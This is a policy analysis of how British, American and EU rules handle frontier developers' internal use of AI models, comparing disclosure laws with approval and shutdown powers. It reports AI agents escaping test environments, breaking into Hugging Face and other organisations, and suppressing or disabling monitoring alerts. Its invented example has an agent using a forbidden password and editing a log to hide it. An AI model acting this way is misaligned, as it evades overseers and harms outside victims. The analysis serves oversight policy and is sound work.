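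The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in British policy. One is insufficient controls on how developers train, contain and internally use their models before release. A separate gap is the lack of powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment. The committee also lists missing powers to obtain access to models, verify safety claims and require incident reports.

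The committee praised the institute's work but said voluntary cooperation is not enough, because it does not guarantee that officials will see a new model before release, that developers will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when officials and a company disagree about a model's safety.

OpenAI's late report of the Medicare break-in had already illustrated the second problem, and no British law would have required the company to report it sooner.

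The third reason most directly supports a power to stop internal use. Even a regulator with expert staff and full access to a model can only give its opinion if the company makes the final decision. The committee concluded that the government, which is accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide how much risk society should accept.

This settles who should decide but leaves the conditions for using the power to further work. The first of the ten gaps is that Britain has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. The government would need such definitions before it could consistently apply a power to stop internal use, or show a court why it had used the power against one model and not another. The committee also recommended combining several approaches, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention on AI safety.

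The main practical objection is that the power would have limited reach abroad. The committee acknowledged that companies based in the United States and China build most of the advanced models, outside Britain's jurisdiction. A British minister could keep a model from British customers but could not easily halt a training run in California. The power would have more effect on Google DeepMind, whose headquarters are in London, although its American parent might then move the work elsewhere.

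The government has moved towards some of the committee's ideas without promising a law. In September, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), wrote to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 30 November, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, answered Byrne's questions about companies that use AI to improve AI. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

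Burnham read from a letter that the institute had just sent him. It warned, with much uncertainty, that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. He then offered four principles as the start of an international conversation before Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies:

- People must keep control of AI at every level, notice when it goes wrong and be able to intervene.
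- Developers must be open about the risks they know of and report incidents rapidly.
- Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage risk, possibly from inside the laboratories.
- Governments and developers should maximise AI's benefits and keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

Byrne said these echoed the committee's report. The first comes closest to a power to stop internal use, but Burnham did not say who would intervene or under what law. He said that he had spoken directly to leading developers, including Anthropic, and that even some people in the laboratories thought intervention was needed.

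### The Sanders and Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, went further than any of these proposals. According to *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI, broadly meaning AI far more capable than people, along with systems with certain listed "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

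Congress would decide in advance which systems to ban. The government would then need to show only that a system fits the definition. This would avoid the difficulty in Anthropic's draft, where officials must prove that a disaster is imminent. If developing such a system were illegal, a company could not escape the ban by keeping it to itself.

Reason objects in its headline that too broad a list of precursor traits could make AI that people already use illegal. Other AI laws also have imperfect definitions, but the consequences of a mistake are smaller. A badly drawn threshold in SB 53 leads a company to write an unnecessary summary, whereas a badly drawn list of traits could get a product banned. If the list is too narrow, developers could build something equally dangerous that lacks the listed traits.

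Amodei's objection to a pause also applies here, because an American ban would not bind developers in China. Lifland accepts that problem but would still have the United States pause first, to show China that it is serious, and resume as slowly as possible if negotiations failed.

More than 70 British MPs and peers made a similar attempt in September, when they asked Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence proposed by the MP Alex Sobel, but the government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

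In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress. It would apply more directly to internal use, because a model that builds its successor does so inside the company. The ban would also need to define recursive self-improvement in a way that excludes the routine help with coding and data that Amodei describes. Customers would not see violations, so officials could enforce the ban only if developers reported their research truthfully or inspectors could examine it.

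## Why governments, developers and safety advocates settled on disclosure

By December 2026, three American states and the European Union had enacted rules that cover at least part of how developers use their own models. All four require reports but not permission. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls the three state laws a "de facto national compliance standard", since developers of frontier models will operate in those states anyway.

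| Regime | Who receives the reports | When | What the public sees | Who can order a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Cal OES | Summaries of internal risk every three months, or on the developer's own schedule; incidents within 15 days | The developer's framework, but not the summaries or incident reports | Nobody, under the act |
| New York, rewritten RAISE Act (from 2027) | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Summaries every three months unless the office agrees otherwise; incidents within 72 hours | The framework, but not the summaries or incident reports | Nobody, under the act |
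| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | The state emergency agency, and the Attorney General for incidents | Summaries every three months unless the agency agrees otherwise; incidents within 72 hours | From 2028, the framework and a redacted audit report | Nobody, under the act |
| European Union, AI Act and Code of Practice | The AI Office | Notice within two weeks of reaching the computing threshold; a Model Report at release; incidents within 2 to 15 days | A summary of the framework where the Code requires one | The Commission, for models on the European market; its power over purely internal use is doubtful |

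The federal government has no reporting statute, although the Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic worked as a stop under export law.

The four regimes are less independent of one another than they appear in the table. The Washington think tank CSIS traces the resemblance to a small circle of people who worked on several of them. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired the working group on technical risk for the EU's Code of Practice. Rishi Bommasani co-wrote the California report and was a vice-chair of the Code's transparency group. Many of the same civil society organisations took part on both sides of the Atlantic, some with the same funders, and the same few companies commented on every draft. The four governments did not choose disclosure independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence that it is the right policy than four separate decisions would have been.

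### What governments said, and what they lacked

Legislators in California and New York wrote some of their reasons into the laws. The California Legislature noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. It therefore wanted "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", along with "a robust and transparent evidence environment". It described catastrophic risk as a "concern" about what advanced systems could do. A legislature that is unsure how large a danger is can justify asking for information more easily than refusing permission.

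In the same findings, California's legislators acknowledged that safety "will depend in part" on developers taking due care. They also left the matter open, writing that models from smaller companies may become dangerous and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

The New York State Senate copied most of these findings into the rewritten RAISE Act. In California's text, incident reports are meant to help the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" when dangerous capabilities emerge. The Senate shortened this to "monitor effectively", which is more accurate because neither act lets its agency stop a model.

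The design of the laws suggests a shortage of staff, although neither set of findings mentions one. California sent the reports to an emergency office and did not require anyone there to read the summaries. New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of running their schemes, presumably because neither state already had a suitable team. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, argue that money alone would not solve this and expect officials with enough time and technical skill to remain scarce.

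A regulator who refuses permission also needs a test that the model has failed. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that researchers disagree about how to measure dangerous tendencies such as deception, and about which results should cause concern. If those tendencies arise, they will probably arise during training, when a model's abilities are hardest to determine. A regulator who blocked a model on such uncertain evidence would have trouble defending the decision in court. A disclosure law lets the government put off deciding whether to block models while it learns more.

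American states may also have had a political reason for caution, though this is an inference. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it. That December, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thought the California and New York laws could be prime targets. California's SB 53 was already law by then, but Governor Hochul settled the changes to New York's RAISE Act that same month, and federal pressure may have influenced her alongside the objections she stated.

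Approval had even less support in Europe. According to CSIS, member state governments were reluctant to put any obligations on frontier developers, and even the strictest members of the European Parliament never considered a mandatory shutdown power like the one in SB 1047. Because generative AI was so new, legislators wrote four broad duties and left the details to the Code of Practice.

### What developers accepted

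Among the developers, Anthropic made the clearest public case for disclosure. Its 2025 proposal, the Frontier Model Transparency Framework, recommended that legislators at any level of government require only the largest developers to disclose their safety practices. CSIS compared it with eight other frameworks and placed it among the two lightest, along with the commitments that 20 companies signed at the Seoul AI summit in 2024.

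Anthropic's proposal was also the only one of the nine without measures to protect models from theft or unauthorised access, which CSIS found surprising. Anthropic supported SB 53, which went further than the company's own proposal by including the security of unreleased models.

A law requiring companies to publish a framework added little burden for those that already did, and it put the same duty on competitors that had published less. That probably made disclosure attractive to the leading companies, though OpenAI still opposed SB 53. Once California had acted, matching laws in other states could also give them a single national standard.

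Confidential filing dealt with one of the developers' main objections, that disclosure could expose their secrets. A company's methods for speeding up its own research may be among its most valuable secrets, and Anthropic guards them closely, as its redactions of METR's November study show.

Disclosure also left developers in control of timing. A company that reports every quarter can start using a new model on the day its training ends, whereas under an approval system it would have to wait while its rivals kept going. CSIS suggests that companies favour flexible rules so they can make decisions that suit their own products and organisation, and warns against assuming they simply want less safety. Either motive would lead a company to support the same law, so their lobbying can't show which mattered more.

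Governments, developers and safety advocates did not agree on outside evaluation. When drafts of the EU's Code required it, the industry said this went beyond the AI Act, while Bengio insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The final Code requires outside evaluation, but a company may skip it if the model resembles one already considered safe or if the company cannot find suitable experts. California added an audit requirement in July 2025 and removed it within weeks. Yet the same companies have voluntarily let government testers examine their models. By May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers evidently objected less to outsiders examining a model than to a law that let outsiders delay or judge it.

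### What safety advocates wanted

People who disagreed about SB 1047 had agreed on transparency before SB 53 existed. In October 2024, a few weeks after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo published an article together in *Time*. Ball, a policy researcher who later joined the White House science office, had opposed the bill. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly, and had criticised the company for resisting the bill. They asked developers to tell the public when a model in development reaches a major new capability, to publish how they intend their models to behave and why they consider them safe, and to protect whistleblowers. The first request would have covered models that nobody outside the company could use.

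People who disagree about the size of a danger can want the same reports for opposite reasons. Someone who thinks the danger is small expects the reports to show this and discourage heavier rules, while someone who fears a catastrophe expects them to show that those rules are needed. Ball and Ramakrishnan say in their paper that they may disagree about what the law should require, but they agree that a main task of regulation, at least for now, is to reduce uncertainty about the risks. Such an agreement is easy to reach while there is little evidence, but it becomes harder to keep once the evidence starts to favour one side.

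Groups that wanted stricter rules had a more immediate reason to compromise, because the governor had just vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047. The California Legislature's analysis names three sponsors of SB 53. Two of them, Economic Security California Action and Encode, had also sponsored SB 1047, so a disclosure law was probably not their first choice. They continued to support SB 53 after its audit requirement was removed, presumably because they preferred a modest law to another strict bill that the governor would veto.

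The law helped safety advocates because it let the state hold companies to their own safety promises. It could also show which companies were doing the least. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, which found that only three of seven developers reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale harms such as bioterrorism.

Advocates who hoped a first law would lead to stronger ones have had mixed results. Illinois added audits to California's text, but New York's governor used the same text to weaken a bill that had already passed.

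### The missing event

A company releases a particular version of a model to customers on a particular day, and a government can require a document, a test or a licence before then. Kwon and Casper observed that internal use has no such date, because staff keep changing the models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan show how hard it would be to define a "new model" in a way that solves this. Developers often build models by adjusting or combining existing ones. If every small adjustment counted, companies would file constantly and officials would be busy reviewing trivial changes. A law that covered only major changes would have to say which technical features make a change major, and nobody knows this reliably. A threshold based on computing power is also hard to define, because a company must decide whether to count failed training runs or the computing power it used to generate training data.

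Their hardest example comes from internal use. Suppose a company's most powerful model, which the law covers, discovers a more efficient design, and the company uses it to train a second model with less computing power than the law's threshold. Lawmakers could cover the second model because of where its design came from, but they would then have to decide how much the first model contributed compared with the human researchers, and whether the same rule applied to a third model that the second one helped design.

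Lawmakers could instead require the reports at release, when companies already write safety documents. But staff may have used the model for months by then, so the report would come after much of the danger it describes. Employees might also rush the work, because companies are in a great hurry just before a release. A company that never releases a model would never have to report on it, and a demanding rule at release could even encourage companies to keep their best models internal.

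Requiring a report before internal use begins would correct the order of events, but it would create the same rush at an earlier stage. It would also force companies to disclose models that their competitors don't know about. The states mostly avoided the problem by requiring reports on a fixed schedule. Under a quarterly rule, nobody has to decide when an old model became a new one, and a report is due whether or not the company has released anything.

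Quarterly reports work well only if the findings about last quarter's models are a fair guide to this quarter's. That requires gradual progress and safeguards strong enough for models somewhat more capable than the company's current ones. Both conditions become less likely when AI speeds up AI research, so the reports should then come more often. So far, however, the pressure has been to report less often. Davis Wright Tremaine advises large developers to consider whether to negotiate a schedule with New York that would require fewer summaries.

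### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company rather than the model. They compare medicines with banking. It makes sense to examine a drug itself, because nothing the manufacturer does after shipping it is likely to make it more dangerous. Regulators supervise a bank as a whole because its products depend on how it operates every day, and a failure in its procedures can make a safe product risky overnight.

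Like a bank, a frontier developer can pose risks that depend on how the whole company operates, not only on its individual products. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a misaligned model that helps build new models or monitors the company's security, so its failure spreads to everything it works on. Other dangers don't come from a model at all, such as the theft of a valuable training method or an employee who sabotages a safety system. Models can also be dangerous in combination. A company might have a highly capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has such knowledge. Testing each model alone could miss what they might do together.

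Under a company-based rule, the developer would report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in the models it is "training, storing, or deploying". Between those reports, it would disclose any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm, whatever the company calls that decision. SB 53 requires the regular reports but not the disclosures between them.

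SB 53 mixes model-based and company-based regulation, because the computing power used to train a model triggers duties that often concern the company's conduct. Ball and Ramakrishnan had described a similar mixture as a possible intermediate step. They would prefer to define covered companies by their spending, for example $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

That change would help with internal use because it would cover a company that spent heavily on research but sold little, which SB 53's revenue test can miss. It would also make the law less dependent on training estimates. According to Epoch AI figures cited by CSIS, only three models were above California's threshold in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. About fifteen others fell between the EU's threshold and California's. These are outside estimates, but they suggest that the state laws could miss many models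 that the EU covers.

Companies might try to split their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. They admit that they lack a good answer for dangerous models from smaller developers.

A government that supervises companies can still require approval. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of possible requirements, from transparency to regulation like that of nuclear plants, which need an operating licence for each site and are continuously inspected. They don't choose between them. A government could similarly license a company to conduct frontier research, inspect it regularly and withdraw the licence if its precautions were poor. Because the licence would cover the company, the government would never have to decide when a model became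 new.

New York's registration rule already provides part of a licensing system, and the Illinois General Assembly adopted a similar rule with yearly renewal. To turn registration into a licence, legislators would have to add safety conditions and a power to refuse. The lack of an event to trigger approval therefore explains why nobody approves each internal model, but not why nobody licenses the companies. The shortage of staff and agreed tests better explains that, along with developers' wish to keep the decision for themselves.

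### The case against pre-approval in 2026

Debate over requiring approval resumed in spring 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos. Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would require advanced models to be "proven safe" before release, as medicines are. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, later said the government was "not in the business of picking winners and losers".

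That May, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, argued against pre-approval in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*. He accepts that the concerns about hacking are legitimate. But he thinks a model is closer to software or a book than to a drug, and American law has long rejected government approval of publications. Reviews would also be slow. Developers often work in cycles of months, while the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft.

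Castro also expects politics to distort the decisions. He cites Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department and asks how it would have gone if officials could easily have delayed the company's models. He also argues that foreign developers would continue regardless, and that anyone could download their open models. He would rather give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation more money to test models in partnership with companies, and fix the insecure software that makes AI hacking dangerous.

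He was arguing against approval of releases, and some of his arguments are weaker when applied to internal use. The comparison with publishing barely applies, because a company that has a model rewrite its training code isn't publishing anything. Open models from abroad are also less relevant. If an American company's internal agent breaks into someone's computers, it does the same damage whether or not a Chinese laboratory has a similar model. International competition remains a serious objection, since a company that has to wait for approval may fall behind one that doesn't.

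Supporters of approval can answer the objection about delay by proposing a shorter review. Amodei's suggested waiting period of 60 to 90 days is much closer to the industry's pace than an aircraft review. But delaying internal use by that long could still set a company back, because a new model speeds up the work on the next one. People who worry about runaway research want the delay because it would slow this process, so the two sides disagree more about whether a delay would be good than about what it would do.

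Castro's warning about politics looked justified within weeks, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. But the government did this without a pre-approval law, and Anthropic responded by asking for a statutory process rather than an end to such powers.

Castro's alternative, which relies on testing agreements and repairing vulnerable software, would not address most internal use. The agreements mainly cover models being prepared for release, and repairing software would do little about a model that sabotages its developer's research.

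### Which reasons still hold

The lack of evidence was a strong reason for caution in 2024 but is a much weaker one now. Developers have since confirmed that models under test broke into outside organisations, and Anthropic has published detailed admissions of failures in its own monitoring. The danger from unreleased models is no longer only theoretical, though the evidence that such a model could cause a catastrophe is still indirect.

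Governments still have no agreed tests, which is a good reason not to rely on approval. METR's reviewers, who know the field well, weren't confident in October that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and a regulator would have to rely on similar methods. But this could support caution about either requiring approval or allowing use without it, depending on who bears the burden of proof. Staffing has improved at the AI Office in Brussels, which is still hiring, but the states have yet to show that they can examine a model.

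Developers want to protect their secrets as much as ever, but their interest in controlling when models are deployed has become more complicated. In June and July, the government decided when two companies could offer their best models, even though no law required its approval. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, and by November Amodei wanted the government to be able to block internal use. Some of the companies that once had the most to gain from a law with no power to stop deployment now see advantages in a law with that power, or at least in helping to write it.

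Safety advocates now have their first statute, so they have less reason to accept almost any law that could pass. They also hoped the reports would provide evidence for stronger laws, but the confidentiality that made the reports acceptable gets in the way. Advocates aren't allowed to read the summaries, so they can't quote them, and California's annual report will cover incidents but may not include anything from the summaries.

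New York and Illinois left a way around this. Their agencies must also report to legislators on anything the agencies consider relevant to frontier model safety, and recommend changes to the law if they see a need. An official who had read two years of summaries could use such a report to explain what was wrong with the summaries without naming a company. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029.

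## Whether disclosure without a power to stop reduces the risk

Critics of the disclosure laws argue that an internal model can do harm before any customer uses it, and that during that time the developer alone decides whether to continue. In their view, a report changes nothing unless someone who reads it can act, so if the law gives nobody that power, the danger remains even when the developer files everything on time.

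The attack on Hugging Face supports the first part of this argument, since its main driver was a model that only OpenAI could use. The claim that reports change nothing is harder to judge, because disclosure might make developers more careful, expose them to lawsuits, help employees speak up, lead to stronger laws, or warn officials who have other powers.

### The case against relying on reports

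In a November 2025 memo titled *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) welcomed California's SB 53 as a first step. ARI's main complaint was that a developer could find a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use and have no duty under the law to reduce it.

ARI also objected to the lack of systematic checks and minimum standards, and to how easily a company can drop a commitment. A large company could publish a framework saying, in effect, that it does almost nothing about these risks because it doesn't think they matter. If officials learned from a report that a catastrophe was imminent, SB 53 would give them no authority to respond. The memo quotes Newsom, who signed the law, as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

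ARI is right that California doesn't require developers to reduce a known risk, though a developer whose own framework promises to reduce it must do so. In its memo, ARI mainly warned against stopping at SB 53. California passes hundreds of bills a year and can fix a weak law, whereas Congress may take years to update one. ARI held up New York's original RAISE Act as the better model, but within weeks New York's legislature had agreed to replace it with California's text.

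ARI was mostly concerned with what happens once officials know of a danger. In January 2026 Kwon and Casper asked whether officials would know at all, and found three gaps in the American and European rules. The rules don't clearly define which internal uses they cover. Models are assessed at fixed points, although staff keep changing them. Regulators also depend on companies to tell them which models exist and what those models can do.

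Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then trains further every day in February, while connecting it to new tools. By March it may be much more capable, but the company need not have disclosed anything if it judged each change too small to matter. They call quarterly reports on such a system "periodic snapshots of moving targets". Incident reports are also limited, because they cover failures but not normal operation, so a regulator has nothing to compare a worrying trend with.

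They don't recommend one solution, but they think no reporting rule will work without credible consequences. One of their suggestions is to bar a company from releasing models until it shows that its internal use complies with the rules. This would give a regulator influence over internal use without a power to stop it directly, although a company that never meant to release its best model would lose little.

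### Care taken because others will read

A developer may be more careful if it expects others to read about its conduct. This works only if those readers have enough expertise to understand the report, something to compare it with, and a way to impose consequences for a bad answer. Researchers, journalists and rivals can all read a published framework, and some of them may meet these conditions. California's confidential summaries go only to a few officials, who are not required to read them.

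The best evidence for this effect comes from Anthropic. While gathering material to show METR, the company found a break-in it had missed for seven months. But METR's staff were invited experts who were going to see internal evidence, and an official who receives a short summary has much less to work with.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If that is right, the prospect of public criticism had not led the company to build monitoring that worked.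 No court has ruled on the complaint's allegations.

The case also provides a rare figure for how much a developer leaves out. OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Many of the others may have been trivial, but outsiders couldn't press the company to explain incidents they didn't know about, and the number came out only through an official investigation.

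### Liability for broken promises and misleading statements

The threat of a lawsuit can make a developer careful if its promises are precise, someone can detect a breach, and losing the case would cost more than complying. SB 53 lets the Attorney General sue large developers that fail to follow their own frameworks or misstate their risks.

In September 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its commitment to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group could check this because the commitment was to publish something. Outsiders can't see whether a developer has kept a promise to limit what an internal model may do.

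California relied on older laws when it sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community shares. Pho notes that the state had already said the attack on Hugging Face didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

The financial penalties might matter little to a company of OpenAI's size. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI organisations named in the suit, the total would be $400,000, though it might count misleading public statements quite differently. The court orders the state wants would matter more, because a judge could require OpenAI to change how it tests its models, and so limit internal use in a way SB 53 does not provide for.

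Disclosure could help such lawsuits by showing what a developer knew. Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that the attack "was entirely foreseeable" (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). A company that has described a danger in its own risk assessment will find it harder to argue in court that nobody could have expected it. This gives developers a reason to address the dangers they report, even if the regulator never acts.

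Using disclosures in lawsuits also gives developers a reason to disclose less. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta's complaint uses OpenAI's admissions, including its report that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that the lawsuit seemed to single it out over a challenge facing every major laboratory. Other developers' lawyers may conclude that frank reports are risky. A law could reduce this problem by protecting honest reports and punishing concealment, which is roughly what Representative Moran's federal bill attempts.

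### Whistleblowing

Employees can fill some of the gaps in a developer's reports. Kwon and Casper point out that this depends on insiders who recognise a problem, understand why it matters to a regulator, and accept the career risk that remains despite the law's protection. The official they tell must also be able to act on the information.

SB 53 protects fewer people than its supporters wanted. According to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. The experts Newsom consulted in autumn 2026 recommended protecting contractors and former employees too. Former employees matter because some people speak up only after they leave, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may have made those who remain more cautious.

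The events of 2026 don't show whether this route works. The best-known incidents came to light through companies' announcements, victims' investigations and outside reviews. But employees can report in confidence, so a warning that led the state to act quietly might never become public.

An employee's warning can arrive much earlier than a company's quarterly summary. But without a power to stop internal AI use, the Attorney General can go to court only if the company has broken a law or a promise. If an engineer reports that a model is dangerous but that the company has followed its own weak rules, the state may be unable to act on the report.

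### Evidence for better laws

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer, Ziosi and others, defends SB 53 mainly as a way to learn. Singer and colleagues think the law eases the evidence dilemma that the California working group described, because companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, while public bodies verify the companies' claims. In their view, lawmakers can then write better rules.

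They call the law a "critical first step" but say California also needs better evaluations, fuller reporting of serious incidents, and a response to AI that fully automates AI research. Much depends on decisions officials still have to make, such as how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort urgent incident reports from routine ones.

Their defence is persuasive about the value of evidence but less so about verification, because SB 53 provides neither audits nor access to full assessments. The state could verify a company's claims through a separate investigation, as it did with OpenAI, but it would first need a reason to investigate.

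After working on the report, three contributors moved to organisations with an interest in the policy. Michael Chen joined Cal OES, which receives the companies' reports. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the California working group, joined Anthropic and is now its chief global affairs officer. Dean Ball, who was on the project's advisory group, moved to OpenAI. The law regulates both companies, so readers of this defence of it should know about the moves. The moves don't make the argument wrong, and Chen's experience could help Cal OES read the companies' reports well.

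The defence works only if evidence reaches lawmakers, changes their minds and produces a new law in time. California has completed part of this process. In September 2026 Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up new laws on AI auditors and consulted four outside experts. The resulting recommendations, which appear in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), would have the state set safety standards for all AI developers and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. They would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to build its own successors.

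Under the recommendations described in Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and show that they can shut down their models. Newsom was recommending a more direct power to stop than SB 1047 contained, two years after he vetoed that bill partly for lack of evidence.

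Disclosure evidently helped change the governor's position, but the reports under SB 53 may have contributed little. His office cited dozens of incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. The public knew about such incidents mostly because companies and victims announced them.

Timing is the harder condition to meet. California bills usually take effect the following January, so a faster change needs an urgent law passed by a two-thirds vote, a budget measure or executive action (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. Newsom ordered agencies to speed up two laws, but neither requires anyone to hire an auditor. One creates a voluntary scheme for approved auditors, with criteria due in May 2027, and the other requires auditors to register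 from 2029. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly with the legislature on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority".

### Emergency action under other powers

Officials may be able to use another law to stop a danger that a report reveals. This works only if that law covers what the developer is doing and the officials who enforce it learn of the danger in time.

The Commerce Department showed in June that the federal government can act quickly, but export control was poorly suited to internal use because it depended on employees' nationality. California Attorney General Bonta used nuisance law, which was better suited but much slower. He announced his investigation in September and served OpenAI with the subpoena described in CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* on 30 September. He sued about four months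 after the attack, and any court order would come later.

Neither case shows a confidential report leading to emergency action. Officials in Washington were worried about a public model, and the attack on Hugging Face became public without SB 53. A confidential report might work better if it concerned a danger nobody else had noticed, provided Cal OES recognised its importance and passed it to someone who could act.

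The shutdown power that Newsom's experts recommended would leave less to improvisation. It would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, so the company would still get the first chance to act. ARI also wanted federal experts to plan for AI emergencies and have legal authority to respond. Such a power would depend on prompt incident reports, which is a good reason to propose the two together.

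### One model under three sets of rules

An invented example illustrates these differences. On day 5, a large developer in San Francisco starts using a new model for its own research. On day 40, engineers discover that an agent running on the model has used a password it was forbidden to use and edited a log to hide this. Nobody has been hurt. The developer fixes the fault it can find and keeps using the model. On day 120, it releases the model in the United States and Europe.

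Suppose instead that an approval rule requires permission before internal use and gives a regulator 60 days to decide. The developer applies on day 5, gets permission, and starts using the model on day 65. If everything else happens at the same pace, the engineers discover the problem on day 100 and the release moves to day 180.

| Moment | California's SB 53 | EU rules | Invented approval rule |
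|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use begins | Day 5: only the developer has to know | Day 5: the Commission should already know that the model exists | Day 65: the regulator has seen test results and said yes |
| The agent hides what it did | Day 40: staff know; Cal OES hears by day 55 if this counts as a critical safety incident | Day 40: staff know; the AI Office hears by day 45 if this counts as a serious cybersecurity breach | Day 100: staff know; the regulator hears only if its permission requires reports |
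| Who can stop internal use at that point | The developer, or a court if the state can bring a case under another law | The developer; the Commission's power is doubtful | The developer, and the regulator if it can withdraw permission |
| Release | Day 120: the public gets a transparency report | Day 120: the AI Office gets a Model Report and can act on European sales | Day 180: a further check only if the rule also covers release |

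Under SB 53, the agent's conduct probably counts as deceiving the developer to get around its controls. But it is reportable only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does. If the developer files a report on day 55, Cal OES has 65 days before the release to ask questions and alert the Attorney General or federal officials, but it can't order the developer to stop. If the agent had used the password openly, the developer would have had no incident to report.

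If the developer decides that the event doesn't qualify, Cal OES may learn of it from the next quarterly summary, but only if the developer included it in a risk assessment. With a summary every 90 days, the next one could arrive anywhere between day 40 and day 130. The average wait would be 45 days, with a one in nine chance of the summary arriving after the release.

The Commission starts with more information and more power. It can demand documents, and a warning on day 60 might persuade the developer, which wants European customers on day 120, to limit internal use too. If an agent's misuse of a password inside its own company doesn't count as a serious breach, the AI Office may hear nothing until the Model Report arrives. The Commission would also have much less influence if the developer never planned to sell the model.

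The approval rule delays all internal use by 60 days, but it prevents the deception only if the regulator's tests reveal it. In this example, the engineers found the problem after 35 days of real work, so a test before use could easily have missed it. If it did, and the permission were final, the regulator would be no better placed than Cal OES. To do better, it would need continued disclosure after approval and the power to stop use by withdrawing permission.

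### How much a model can change between reports

Delay matters more when models improve quickly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that the length of the tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly in software, and a task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. At that rate, the length grows by a factor of about 1.8 (2^(3/3.6)) over a three-month reporting interval.

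| Time between an event or report and the next chance to learn of a change | Growth in task length at METR's pace |
|---|---|
| 48 hours, the proposed Californian deadline for incidents | About 1 percent |
| 15 days, the current Californian deadline for incidents | About 10 percent |
| 3 months, the usual interval between summaries | About 1.8-fold |
| 1 year, the interval between Illinois audits | About 10-fold |

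The best public models now handle tasks of up to 27 hours. At the current pace, they would reach about 48 hours in another quarter. In the invented example, 115 days pass between the start of internal use and release, which is enough time for the task length to double. By the time the public reads the transparency report, the developer might well already be using a considerably more capable successor.

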